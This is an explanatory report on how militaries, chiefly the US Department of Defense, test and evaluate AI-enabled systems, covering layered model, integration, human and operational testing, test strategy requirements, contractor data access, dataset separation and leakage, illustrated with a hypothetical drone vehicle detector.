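# Testing Military AI Systems: Layered Programmes of Test, Evaluation and Assurance

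## How weapons are normally tested and what machine learning changes

Military testing means measuring what a weapon, vehicle or other piece of equipment does, and evaluation means judging from those measurements whether it is good enough for its intended use. Armed forces developed these methods on machines, and later on software that programmers wrote line by line. They now also buy AI-enabled systems, which are weapons, vehicles and software tools that contain one or more AI models. An AI model is a component that has learned from examples how to turn inputs, such as camera images, into predictions, recommendations or actions.

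In Project Maven, an early case, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) wanted commercial computer vision software to help process drone video. *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), part of a National Academies study of AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the project. Such software fits poorly into a test system developed for aircraft and munitions. American guidance, the most detailed any country has published, therefore recommends a layered programme, in which testers examine the model alone, the system that contains it, the people who use the system, and the whole in realistic operations.

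### The conventional sequence

An American weapon traditionally goes through contractor, developmental and operational testing in that order, with live-fire testing alongside.

The company that builds a weapon carries out contractor testing. For an artillery shell, its engineers check that the casing survives the pressure in the gun barrel, that the fuze works, and that each part meets the contract. Developmental testing, in which government test organisations take part, continues throughout design and building to find faults and check the product against its specification. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), it covers components, subsystems, the integration of hardware and software, and production quality. The Air Force Test Center, established in 1951 partly because of an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents, does much of this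 work for the Air Force.

Operational testing checks whether typical soldiers can carry out their mission with the weapon. A shell can meet its specification and still fail this test, for example because crews wearing gloves cannot set the fuze in the dark. The Department of Defense sets the rules in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of the service, which keeps the testers independent of the programme whose product they judge. The manufacturer's employees may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment. Before full-rate production, the agency must run an initial operational test with trained operators in the field under realistic combat conditions. The items tested must be made with the same parts, tools and processes that the factory will use in full-rate production. The agency then reports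 on effectiveness (whether a unit with this equipment can carry out its missions) and suitability (whether the unit can keep it working, supplied and safe in the field). For programmes on a published oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) monitors this testing and reports on it independently.

In live-fire testing, testers assess damage by attacking a vehicle or aircraft with the weapons it is likely to meet, or by firing a munition at the targets it is meant to destroy. For a shell, they count how many rounds it takes to get the desired effect and estimate the harm to the surroundings. The programme manager names the organisations that run the tests. They start with components, early enough for designers to correct weaknesses, and finish with the complete system loaded for combat. Only the Secretary of Defense can waive the complete-system test,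 and the waiver must come with an alternative plan.

According to the National Academies, the Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases, developmental testing followed by operational testing. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both enters service, and some years later the Air Force may declare it fully operational, which ends its development and testing.

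Current policy is less rigid than that sequence. Under the Department of Defense instruction, operational testers are to use suitable data from contractor and developmental tests, assess prototypes early, and run follow-on tests when a fielded system changes. But *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023), which proposes a replacement for the sequence, finds the process largely serial even where programmes combine the phases. The process still draws limited information from a few expensive test events.

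### Why this works for a shell

The sequence rests on a few assumptions that hold well for a shell. The design is fixed, so a round fired in five years will be the same as the ones tested. The Pentagon's rules protect this assumption by requiring programmes to report any major manufacturing change that might affect performance, so that testers can decide whether to revise their plans. The requirements are also easy to write down. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an indirect-fire weapon, whose limits can be stated in a few numbers for minimum and maximum range, precision and rate of fire. Those numbers describe its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which there is evidence that it does.

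Physics does the rest. Nobody can fire a shell at every possible range, so testers fire at a few and interpolate, which means estimating the values in between. Suppose that rounds land on average 60 metres from the aim point at a range of 12 kilometres and 80 metres from it at 16. A straight line between the two gives 70 metres at 14 kilometres. How wrong could that be? If the true curve is smooth, the error of a straight-line estimate is at most

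h² × M / 8

where h is the distance between the test points and M is the sharpest bend (the largest second derivative) that the curve can have between them. Say ballistics and earlier firings show that M is no more than 1 metre per square kilometre. With h at 4 kilometres the error is at most 16 × 1 / 8 = 2 metres, leaving aside measurement error in the two tests. Two test points have covered 4 kilometres of range.

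Physical systems sometimes change behaviour abruptly, but engineers mostly know where this happens. Aircraft and shells do so near the speed of sound, Mach 1, so testers put extra test points there. When the design is fixed, the requirements are clear and performance varies smoothly apart from known exceptions, one set of trials can support a single verdict on every round the factory later makes.

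### What a trained model does to those assumptions

A vehicle detector on a small drone, for example, uses an AI model that receives frames of video and marks anything it classifies as a military vehicle. An operator looks at the marks and decides what to do.

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. To teach a model to recognise trucks, developers show it many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its answers are mostly right. Computer vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no plain meaning to a tester. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which adapts the operational test rules to AI, adds that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. The training data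 are in effect part of the design. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned mostly from desert terrain and may struggle in jungle.

This also makes requirements harder to write. A requirement that the detector find 90 per cent of vehicles means little unless it specifies which vehicles, in what terrain and weather, and in what proportions. The National Academies called it a "fundamental and persistent challenge" to know what requirements to test a model against, both on its own and as part of a larger system.

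**Sensitivity to small changes.** Slightly more propellant sends a shell only slightly further, but a small change in an image can make the detector miss a truck it would otherwise have found. Engineers call this weakness brittleness, and it makes field tests hard to repeat. If the drone flies the same route past the same truck the next morning, the sun will have moved and the camera will shake differently, so the model will receive different pixels. This variation usually comes from the world and the sensors rather than the model. As the National Academies point out, most models are deterministic, with fixed weights that always turn the same input into the same output. Conventional sensing systems also have noisy inputs, but engineers have a much better theory of how those systems respond to noise.

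The detector has too many possible inputs to test them all. If ten factors describe its conditions, such as altitude, camera angle, season, time of day, weather, terrain, vehicle type, camouflage, movement and partial cover, and each has five settings, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one for a minute of flight would take nearly 19 years without a break. These factors are only a human summary of what the model receives. A single greyscale frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 700,000 digits. Almost all of those frames are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that matter.

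**No theory to support interpolation.** Testers could cope with a large space of inputs if they could estimate performance between test points, as they do for the shell. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of vehicles from an altitude of 100 metres and 80 per cent from 300. A straight line gives 85 per cent at 200 metres, but no physical law limits how sharply the detector's performance can bend, so there is no value for M and the formula gives no limit on the error. The detector might find only 40 per cent at 200 metres because the training images included few vehicles of that apparent size. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, gives this lack of an underlying theory as the reason comprehensive testing is so difficult.

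Standard statistical test designs have the same problem, because they choose test points efficiently by assuming that the response between them is continuous and that errors have limits. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, these designs tend to make a machine learning system look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour. Poor performance can occur in patches throughout the operating envelope, not just at its edges, and testers have no equivalent of Mach 1 to guide their search.

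Averages then become a poor guide. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 vehicles, 950 in clear weather and 50 in fog, a detector finds 940 of the vehicles in clear weather and 10 of those in fog. Its recall, the share of real targets that it detects, is 95 per cent overall but 20 per cent in fog. A commander who has read only the overall figure may send the drone out in fog. For this reason the guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and probably by different methods. Testers would use a planned spread of test points for the average and a deliberate search for failures, in which each result guides the next test, for the worst case.

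**Frequent updates.** The same web page overstates things a little, for a system like the detector, when it calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". In 2023 the National Academies observed that most models do not learn by themselves in the field. Developers train them, testers test them, and they stay unchanged until someone installs a new version. Each version is therefore fixed, but it may not last long. A new camouflage pattern or theatre of war is reason enough to retrain, and retraining can break things that used to work, so testers have to repeat earlier tests on the new version (regression testing). If an operational trial takes six months to plan and run and a new version comes out every month, the results apply to a model that is no longer in service. The Department of Defense manual accordingly requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development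 and to continue after the system enters service.

These weaknesses also affect the scales that managers use to track progress. Technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey argue that a model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One good demonstration is strong evidence of how a shell will perform, because the next shell will behave in nearly the same way, but it is much weaker evidence of how a detector will perform over different ground.

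### What does not change

Much of the older practice survives. The drone still has an airframe, a battery and a radio, and engineers test them as they always have. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testers would rely partly on traditional measures to judge whether an AI-enabled combat aircraft can get through air defences and destroy its target. The manual on AI keeps the general rules for operational testing in force, including those requiring trained operators and realistic conditions. The argument for independent testers is, if anything, stronger when the developer also chose the training data.

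Some AI programs, such as expert systems and route planners, follow rules written by people. The guidebook calls these "just software", and testers can use ordinary software testing on them, with all its usual difficulties. Almost all the new problems come from machine learning. Within machine learning, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle detector does. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

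AI is also different from autonomy, although people often use the words interchangeably. A machine has autonomy when it carries out a delegated task without continuous human control, and AI is one way of building such a machine. A drone that flies a fixed search pattern by hand-written rules and turns for home when its battery runs low has some autonomy but no machine learning. The vehicle detector uses machine learning, but its operator makes the decisions. Testers need the distinction because a requirement may call for autonomy, whereas engineers normally choose whether to use AI and can change their minds halfway through a project. The Pentagon publishes separate guidance on the two, and its autonomy guidebook (Department of Defense, 2025) gives more space to topics such as runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes control when an AI component is about to break a safety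 limit.

A US national commission on AI wrote in 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed", and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) repeated the line. The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI in its major programmes, and one speaker told it that the service's testers had no classical training for the job. These findings predate most of the Pentagon's present guidance. The committee's more detailed findings are also less sweeping than the commission's statement. It thought AI testing was closer to modern software testing than to hardware testing, and it asked for designers, testers and users to work together continuously instead of handing the product from one to the next.

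### The four layers

In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance and tools for testing AI, announced four frameworks, on models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). They form the layers of a test programme when arranged from the smallest object to the largest, and each layer can reveal faults that the one below it cannot.

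*Model testing* runs the trained model by itself on images it has not seen before. It is the cheapest way to find out that the detector misses trucks under trees or mistakes farm machinery for armour. It is also the only layer where testers can easily try many thousands of cases. But the images are tidy files on a laboratory computer, so the tests do not reproduce conditions in the field.

*Systems integration testing* examines the model inside the drone, where problems can arise that don't show up in the model's standalone test score. The drone's small processor may need a compressed version of the model, which may not behave quite like the original. A dirty lens or a software update elsewhere in the aircraft can alter the video feed. Parts that work separately can also interact in unplanned ways, which is why CDAO advises adding AI components step by step and testing after each addition.

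*Human-systems integration testing* adds the operator. Even when the detector works as designed, one user may stop looking at its marks after too many false alarms, and another may accept every mark without checking. Testers hope to find calibrated trust, meaning that users rely on the system about as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. CDAO lists thirteen such human factors, including workload, the quality of training and whether users know the system's limits.

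*Operational testing* adds a mission and an enemy to the test. Vehicles hide, decoys appear, the radio link drops out, and the unit has other work to do. A correct detection may reach the artillery too late to be useful, a failure that cannot be attributed to any single component or person. CDAO uses "operational testing" broadly, for any test under realistic mission conditions, and wants such tests to begin during development.

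A higher layer does not replace the ones below it. A field trial might test the detector on only a few dozen vehicles, too few to map where the model fails, and if something goes wrong, the trial alone may not show whether the model, the camera or the operator was at fault. Testing can also move back down the layers. If integration testing shows that the model needs retraining, model testing starts again.

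Every layer needs processes (who does what, and when), methods (how to measure) and resources (data, staff, ranges and tools). The table gives typical entries for the detector.

| Layer | Processes | Methods | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers train and document the model; independent testers check it before integration | Precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall; searches for failures | Realistic labelled images, including some the developer has never seen; data scientists; computing power |
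| Systems integration | Engineers add the model in stages; testers retest after each stage | Tests of function, reliability, security, compatibility and data exchange | Simulators, laboratories with real drone hardware, prototypes |
| Human-systems integration | Users try mock-ups early and the working system later | Observed behaviour, surveys, interviews; comparison of users' reliance with the system's accuracy | Typical soldiers, not engineers or hand-picked crews; human-factors specialists |
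| Operational | An independent agency runs mission trials; monitoring continues in service | Planned trials with extra weight on rare conditions; free play by both sides; checks for declining accuracy | Ranges, trained units, opposing forces, production-standard drones, recording equipment |

The first row's cells are easier to fill than those further down, where the gaps are larger. CDAO already supplies software for the first row through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, listed beside the four frameworks on its resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*. But according to the Department of Defense guidebook, CDAO found no ready-made measures for two of its thirteen human factors: how well a system explains itself, and whether unplanned behaviour emerges when people and machines interact. Simulations were also not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI in early 2025, according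 to the guidebook. Staffing is a longer commitment than it is for a shell. A test team would normally shrink or disband once the weapon was in service, but here it has to stay together, with its tools and budget, for as long as anyone keeps retraining the model.

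## Planning the programme: risk, requirements and access to the developer's data

Testers can use only the data, access and time that a programme has arranged for them, and it must arrange most of these before the developer trains the final model. In the United States, the plan is set out in a test strategy, which states what testers will measure, how, when and with what resources. DoD Manual 5000.101 lists what a test strategy for AI must contain.

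The Department of Defense manual, issued by DOT&E, took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under all of the Pentagon's purchasing routes and extends to special cases such as missile defence, but it excludes generative AI. Advisory guidebooks cover developmental testing of AI instead.

The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date and no amendments. The rules around it are changing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows that a new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one in January 2026. In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense also issued a memorandum ordering less test oversight and simpler test requirements, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025),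 a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

### Finding every AI component

Planning starts with a list of the AI models in the system, which may be longer than the programme office expects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a civilian agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. The agency had no requirement for a chatbot, but the vendor offered it as an extra.

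Besides its detector, the vehicle-detecting drone may contain trained models that testers don't know about. The camera supplier may use one to sharpen the picture, and the battery may contain another that estimates the remaining flight time. A sharpening model can add detail that was never in the scene, which the detector may then mark as a vehicle. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls such models "hidden AI". It recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI techniques that raise new testing problems. It also advises the Pentagon to look for the characteristics that cause those problems instead of relying on a general definition of AI or on suppliers' declarations. A planner might ask whether each component's behaviour was learned from data and whether an update could change it.

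According to the manual, most systems are likely to contain several models, and the test strategy must consider each one and their combined results. The models' separate scores are not enough to determine the combined result, which also depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose that a detector, a tracker and a classifier each handle 90 per cent of vehicles correctly. All three succeed on 90 per cent of vehicles if they fail on the same ones, about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if their errors are independent, and 70 per cent if no two fail on the same vehicle.

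### Describing the mission and rating the consequences

Next, planners describe the mission and the operating envelope. According to the manual, evaluators should establish what the system and its user are supposed to do together, how, and what might prevent it. For the drone, the description could cover daylight reconnaissance over temperate farmland, from 100 to 250 metres, with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. It should also name conditions likely to push the drone outside this envelope, such as sudden fog, because test plans must account for them.

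Planners then ask what would happen if the system failed. The manual requires a mission-based risk assessment that describes the risks to users, the mission and the programme, and quantifies them where possible. Planners use this assessment, and a second one of the level of testing the risk warrants, to help decide the scope of the tests. The manual's procedures do not set a rating scale, so the figures in the following comparison are hypothetical.

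One system forecasts which army trucks will need a new gearbox within a month. The other recognises targets, marking armoured vehicles for a crew that can fire on them. Each produces 1,000 outputs a month, 50 of them wrong. Mechanics inspect a gearbox before replacing it and still carry out routine checks, and they catch 40 of the errors. The gun crew has a video picture and a few seconds to check each output, and catches 45. This leaves ten undetected errors a month from the maintenance system and five from the target-recognition system.

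A maintenance tool may make more errors than a target-recognition system, but its errors lead to an unnecessary gearbox replacement or a truck stranded for a day, whereas a single target-recognition error can kill a busload of civilians. The common shortcut of multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score can hide this difference. On scales of 1 to 5, a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) gets the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5). It is safer to set a minimum depth of testing based on severity alone, then add more testing for likelier errors.

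| | Maintenance forecasting | Target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible error | A truck breaks down on the road | A crew fires on civilians or friendly troops |
| Chance to correct it | Days, through inspections | Seconds, by one crew |
| Model testing | Repair records that the developer has not seen | Unseen images for each terrain and vehicle type, plus a search for failures |
| System and user testing | A trial at one depot beside the existing schedule | Staged integration, then typical crews under time pressure |
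| Operational testing | Several months of ordinary use | Mission trials with decoys, civilian traffic and an opposing force |
| Confidence required | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |

The rating depends on how a model is used, so the same target-recognition model would rate much lower if analysts used it to sort last year's footage. The maintenance tool would rate higher if the army dropped its routine inspections because of it, or applied it to helicopters. Removing the gun crew would let all 50 errors through instead of five. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the related point that when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

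### Turning a wish into a requirement

The same guidebook lists the usual faults of requirements for autonomous systems, which are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. "Reliably identify armoured vehicles" has several of them. "Identify" could mean noticing a vehicle, recognising it as armoured, or telling whose it is. "Reliably" has no number, and the sentence gives no conditions. A testable version might read:

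> The system marks at least 90 per cent of armoured vehicles of the listed types that are at least half in view, within 3 seconds of their entering the picture. It marks no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as armoured. Both figures apply from 100 to 250 metres above temperate farmland, in daylight with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. Testers must demonstrate both with 95 per cent confidence.

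This version has conditions, two metrics, a threshold for each and a confidence level. The confidence level limits the risk of passing a bad system by luck. At 95 per cent, a detector whose true recall is below 90 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. If testers allow no misses at all, they need enough vehicles, n, to satisfy

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 29. At the 80 per cent confidence in the table, 16 would do.

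A test with 29 vehicles and no misses allowed is cheap, but a detector that really finds 95 per cent of vehicles would pass it only 23 per cent of the time. With 154 vehicles, testers can allow nine misses at the same confidence level, and the same detector would pass 76 per cent of the time. Even then, it has to find 145 of the 154, or 94 per cent, to demonstrate a detection rate of at least 90 per cent. The encounters must also be separate. Ten frames of one tank count for little more than one frame, and a column of ten tanks under the same cloud counts for less than ten tanks met on different days. If the programme needs the same assurance for woodland, towns and farmland, it needs 154 encounters in each, or 462 altogether.

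Without the limit on civilian vehicles, a system that marked everything would pass. The limit is set as a share of civilian vehicles because precision, the share of marks that are correct, depends on the mix of vehicles. Suppose a detector marks 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. Among 10 armoured and 90 civilian vehicles, it makes on average 9 correct marks and 1.8 false ones, a precision of 83 per cent. Among 1 armoured and 99 civilian vehicles, the same detector's precision is 31 per cent.

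Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Project Maven, the drone video programme, without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

A first set of metrics may still be wrong. CNAS recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the metrics together, because a model's technical scores may not directly reflect how it performs in operations. This is sensible as long as they make each revision before the test it affects. If a programme changes a threshold after seeing the score, the new threshold only describes how the system already performs.

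### Putting it into the test strategy

Under the Department of Defense manual, the test strategy must cover eleven matters:

1. The two risk assessments, which must inform the whole strategy.
2. Data cards, short documents on how people collected, processed, used and secured each dataset.
3. The process for building and maintaining the test datasets, including the independent one.
4. Model cards, which describe each model's abilities, limits and measured performance.
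5. Model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and how planners will derive others from the mission.
6. Simulation, and how testers will check it against reality, especially for rare or dangerous conditions.
7. The plan for evaluating people and machine as a team.
8. Alignment with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
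9. The measures that testers must repeat in service as sensors, data and threats change.
10. The plan for evaluating the safety of critical AI functions.
11. A plan for monitoring the system and deciding when changes call for more testing.

The eighth item is the hardest to test as written. CNAS recommends that policy offices and engineers translate words like "equitable" into performance figures. For the drone, this might mean limiting false marks in every region where it will fly, since a drone with a good average could still have a high error rate on one population's vehicles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered an October 2026 report by congressional auditors on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons. Officials acknowledged that the projects do not always follow the department's broader AI guidelines closely.

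### Access to write into the contract

The manual binds officials but not companies. A developer has to give testers only what the contract requires, so the manual tells operational testers to work with the programme manager on the contract's terms.

| Access | What testers cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Check whether test images resemble training images, or see which conditions the developer neglected |
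| The model's structure and parameters | Run the model on their own computers without showing the developer their test images, or use its internal workings to search for failures |
| Training methods and settings | Reproduce the developer's results, or judge whether a retrained version came from the same process |
| The developer's computing environment and version records | Establish which version produced which result |
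| Interface documents and software emulations | Connect the model to a simulator, or trace a fault to the data passing between components |
| Safety, software, hardware and mission assurance documents | Build on the developer's safety work instead of repeating it or restricting test flights |

A detector might find 920 of 1,000 vehicles in the developer's test, which has one vehicle per image. That is a recall of 92 per cent, against a requirement of 90 per cent. With access to the training data, testers discover that 600 of the test images are near-copies of training images. The detector found 594 of the vehicles in those images (99 per cent), but only 326 of the 400 in the others (81.5 per cent), which is below the requirement. Without the training data, testers would have only the overall figure, which meets it.

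Companies have reasons to resist giving testers access, since a trained model may be their most valuable property. But testers could examine some material without owning it, by working on the developer's own network under an agreement that forbids copying. The Pentagon should settle the terms while it can still choose another supplier. Air Force test officials told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had in some cases taken an extra year of negotiation. GAO also found that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to obtain a planning tool in time, and then could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

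### When testers join

Both GAO audits suggest that programmes often leave these matters too late. The weapons audit, published in December 2025, covers weapons in general, not just AI. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies and examined the documents of eight programmes. Officials in nearly half of these programmes had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the system. Some programmes formed their test teams only after writing the strategy. Navy test officials said programme managers have little incentive to involve testers early, and many put off testing while they deal with other problems. Findings from eight selected programmes cannot show how common this is, although test officials in all three military departments described similar difficulties.

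GAO made 13 recommendations, including early tester involvement and access to the contractor's digital models. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, that the Navy require agreements for continuous feedback from users. The Navy said its existing policy was enough. The Pentagon called early input from testers sound practice, but said that test policy does not govern acquisition strategies and that the acquisition rules would have to change first. It agreed to change them. In March 2026 GAO still listed the matching recommendation on test policy as open, with revisions planned.

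GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases covered 13 acquisitions at four agencies and 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the acquisitions were the Pentagon's: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army programme for AI infrastructure and testing, and a targeting aid for the XM-30 combat vehicle. The sample does not represent all federal purchases. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, reported difficulty in defining requirements and choosing test methods. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so the next programme could repeat Maven's early mistakes. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect and share these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and the Pentagon agreed.

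Schedule pressure also makes early planning harder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the launch of the CNAS report that the race to field AI before China could constrain testing.

Involving testers early also carries risks. A tester who helped to choose a metric has a reason to defend it, and one who has worked beside the developers for two years may come to share their optimism. The developer may also learn what the test will contain. An artillery shell manufacturer would gain little from knowing this, but a model's developer can add training images that match the test conditions and raise the score without improving the model under other conditions.

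The manual has operational testers help shape the requirements and contracts and also withhold data for the independent test. This combination can work if the developer knows the required conditions but never sees the test images, and if the people who write the final verdict did not advise on the design. A low-risk maintenance tool may not justify separate teams for advice and evaluation, but a target-recognition system does. GAO's weapons audit documented delays from involving testers late but did not examine whether involving them early had biased any results, so the size of the bias risk is unknown. Still, a programme can protect independence at any time before the final test by bringing in new people and new data, whereas it can add a missing access clause only if the developer agrees.

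## Testing the data and the trained model

With access to the developer's data and model, testers can run the model by itself on stored images long before anyone flies the drone. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a team following CDAO's framework for model testing first selects, cleans and formats the data, splits it into separate sets and documents it. The team then chooses a type of model that fits the hardware, chooses the metrics, trains the model, evaluates it on data not used in training, and maintains it after deployment. The framework also covers qualities other than correctness, such as bias and robustness, which is the ability to keep working when conditions change.

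### Four datasets and who holds them

The Department of Defense manual separates the data by purpose and by who may see them.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it; nobody may use it to judge operational performance | The developer, with access for testers |
| Validation | The developer checks progress during training and adjusts settings, such as the size of the model | The developer, with access for testers |
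| Test | Developer and testers measure the finished model on the same data, so that their results are comparable | Both |
| Independent test | Operational testers judge how the model handles data that are new to it and to its developer | The testers, with the trusted agent |

The training, validation and test sets may all come from the same population, such as one summer's flights over one region. The independent set must share no item with them. It must also represent real operations, mix familiar examples with new ones, and allow for faulty inputs. For the vehicle detector, the set could include footage from a region the developer never filmed, with some frames shot through a dirty lens.

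The guidebook describes a simpler, common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data before training and may divide that portion between themselves and outside testers. The model cannot memorise the held-out images, but they come from the same cameras and show the same places and vehicles as the training images, so a test set made only this way would lack the new examples that the manual requires.

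The programme manager appoints the trusted agent together with the operational and live-fire testers. The agent helps them build the test datasets, choose data the developer has not trained on, and withhold those data from the developer. The manual does not define the role further. The role is useful because someone has to check the reserved images for duplicates of the developer's, and the developer cannot do that without seeing the reserved images.

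Keeping data back for testing leaves the developer with less to train the model on. If an army has only 200 pictures of a new enemy vehicle, every picture in the independent set is one fewer for training. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) adds that the Pentagon may hold sensitive mission data that would improve a model but that it cannot share with the company for security reasons.

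### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model or the people building it. In the earlier example of the detector with near-copies in its test set, leakage raised recall from 81.5 to 92 per cent. With video, a random split of the frames can put one frame in the training set and the next, almost identical, in the test set. The remedy is to split by flight, place or individual vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, made no new random splits of radar images because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates.

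A test set can also leak through repeated use. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 88 per cent, and measures them all on the same 400 vehicles. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 91 per cent on average and seem to meet a 90 per cent requirement. The overestimate is smaller when the versions tend to miss the same vehicles, as they usually do.

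The independent set also becomes less useful for testing if testers keep telling the developer which images the model got wrong. They can slow this by reporting results for each condition instead of each image. According to the manual, the independent set should also grow over time.

### Checking the data

Testers first ask who collected the data, when, with which sensor and for what purpose. Images from a sales demonstration, for instance, may show only clean vehicles parked in the open.

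Labels need their own check because the model learns any mistakes in them and testers use them to score it. A simple method is to draw a random sample, have two people relabel it independently, and examine every disagreement. Scattered mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If one labeller called every self-propelled howitzer a tank, the model will learn to do the same, and testers using a test set from that labeller will count the error as correct.

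Testers can check a dataset's coverage by listing the relevant conditions and counting how many combinations of them appear in the data. Four terrains, three kinds of weather, two sensors and five vehicle types make 120 full combinations and 71 pairs, such as snow with a thermal camera. If 64 of the pairs occur at least once, the dataset's pairwise coverage is 90 per cent, and the programme can film the seven missing pairs next. The guidebook lists such measures as current research. It also warns that a test set too similar to the training data reveals little about new conditions, while one that is too different may make the model fail without testers learning much. It found hardly any metrics for how well a dataset matches the real operating environment, so experts have to judge this.

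Counting each condition in a dataset separately can miss a problem that counting pairs of conditions would find. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used 3,316 frames of military and civilian vehicles and people from a European defence project. The dataset includes aerial and ground-level views, two countries, snow and rain, but all the aerial video comes from a site in France and all the ground-level video from one in Norway. If a detector does worse on the aerial video, the cause may be the viewpoint or the site.

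Synthetic images from a simulator or generative model can fill some gaps. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) generated aerial images resembling the region where a detector would work. Training with these images improved a standard detection score by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone.

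Synthetic images are riskier as evidence. A model trained on them will work on real images only if both contain the patterns it relies on, and according to the guidebook, developers and users usually don't know in advance which patterns those are. If a simulator draws every tank with slightly sharper edges than its surroundings, a model may learn to find sharp edges, and it would then also do well on test images from the same simulator. Testers should therefore report results on real and synthetic images separately, and treat a large gap between them as a fault in the simulation until they find another cause.

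Data cards and model cards record what the developer knows about all this. The table gives hypothetical entries for the detector.

| Card | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data card | Source, contact, date and original purpose | Training flights by two units, May to August 2025 |
| Data card | Contents and labels | 40,000 frames, with boxes around 12 types of vehicle |
| Data card | Processing and synthetic additions | Brightness adjustment; 8,000 synthetic frames |
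| Data card | Known limits and risks | No snow; few vehicles under trees |
| Model card | Intended use | Daylight reconnaissance over farmland |
| Model card | Method and results of evaluation, by condition | Recall of 93 per cent in the open and 71 per cent under trees |
| Model card | Known shortcomings | Mistakes combine harvesters for armour |

The guidebook treats a detailed model card as a good sign about the contractor, but the card is still the developer's own account. Its main use is to show testers where to look, which, judging by the entries above, would be at the trees and the harvesters.

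### Counting right and wrong answers

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a target, each answer falls into one cell of a table called the confusion matrix.

| | Model reports a target | Model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| No target | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

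- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all images

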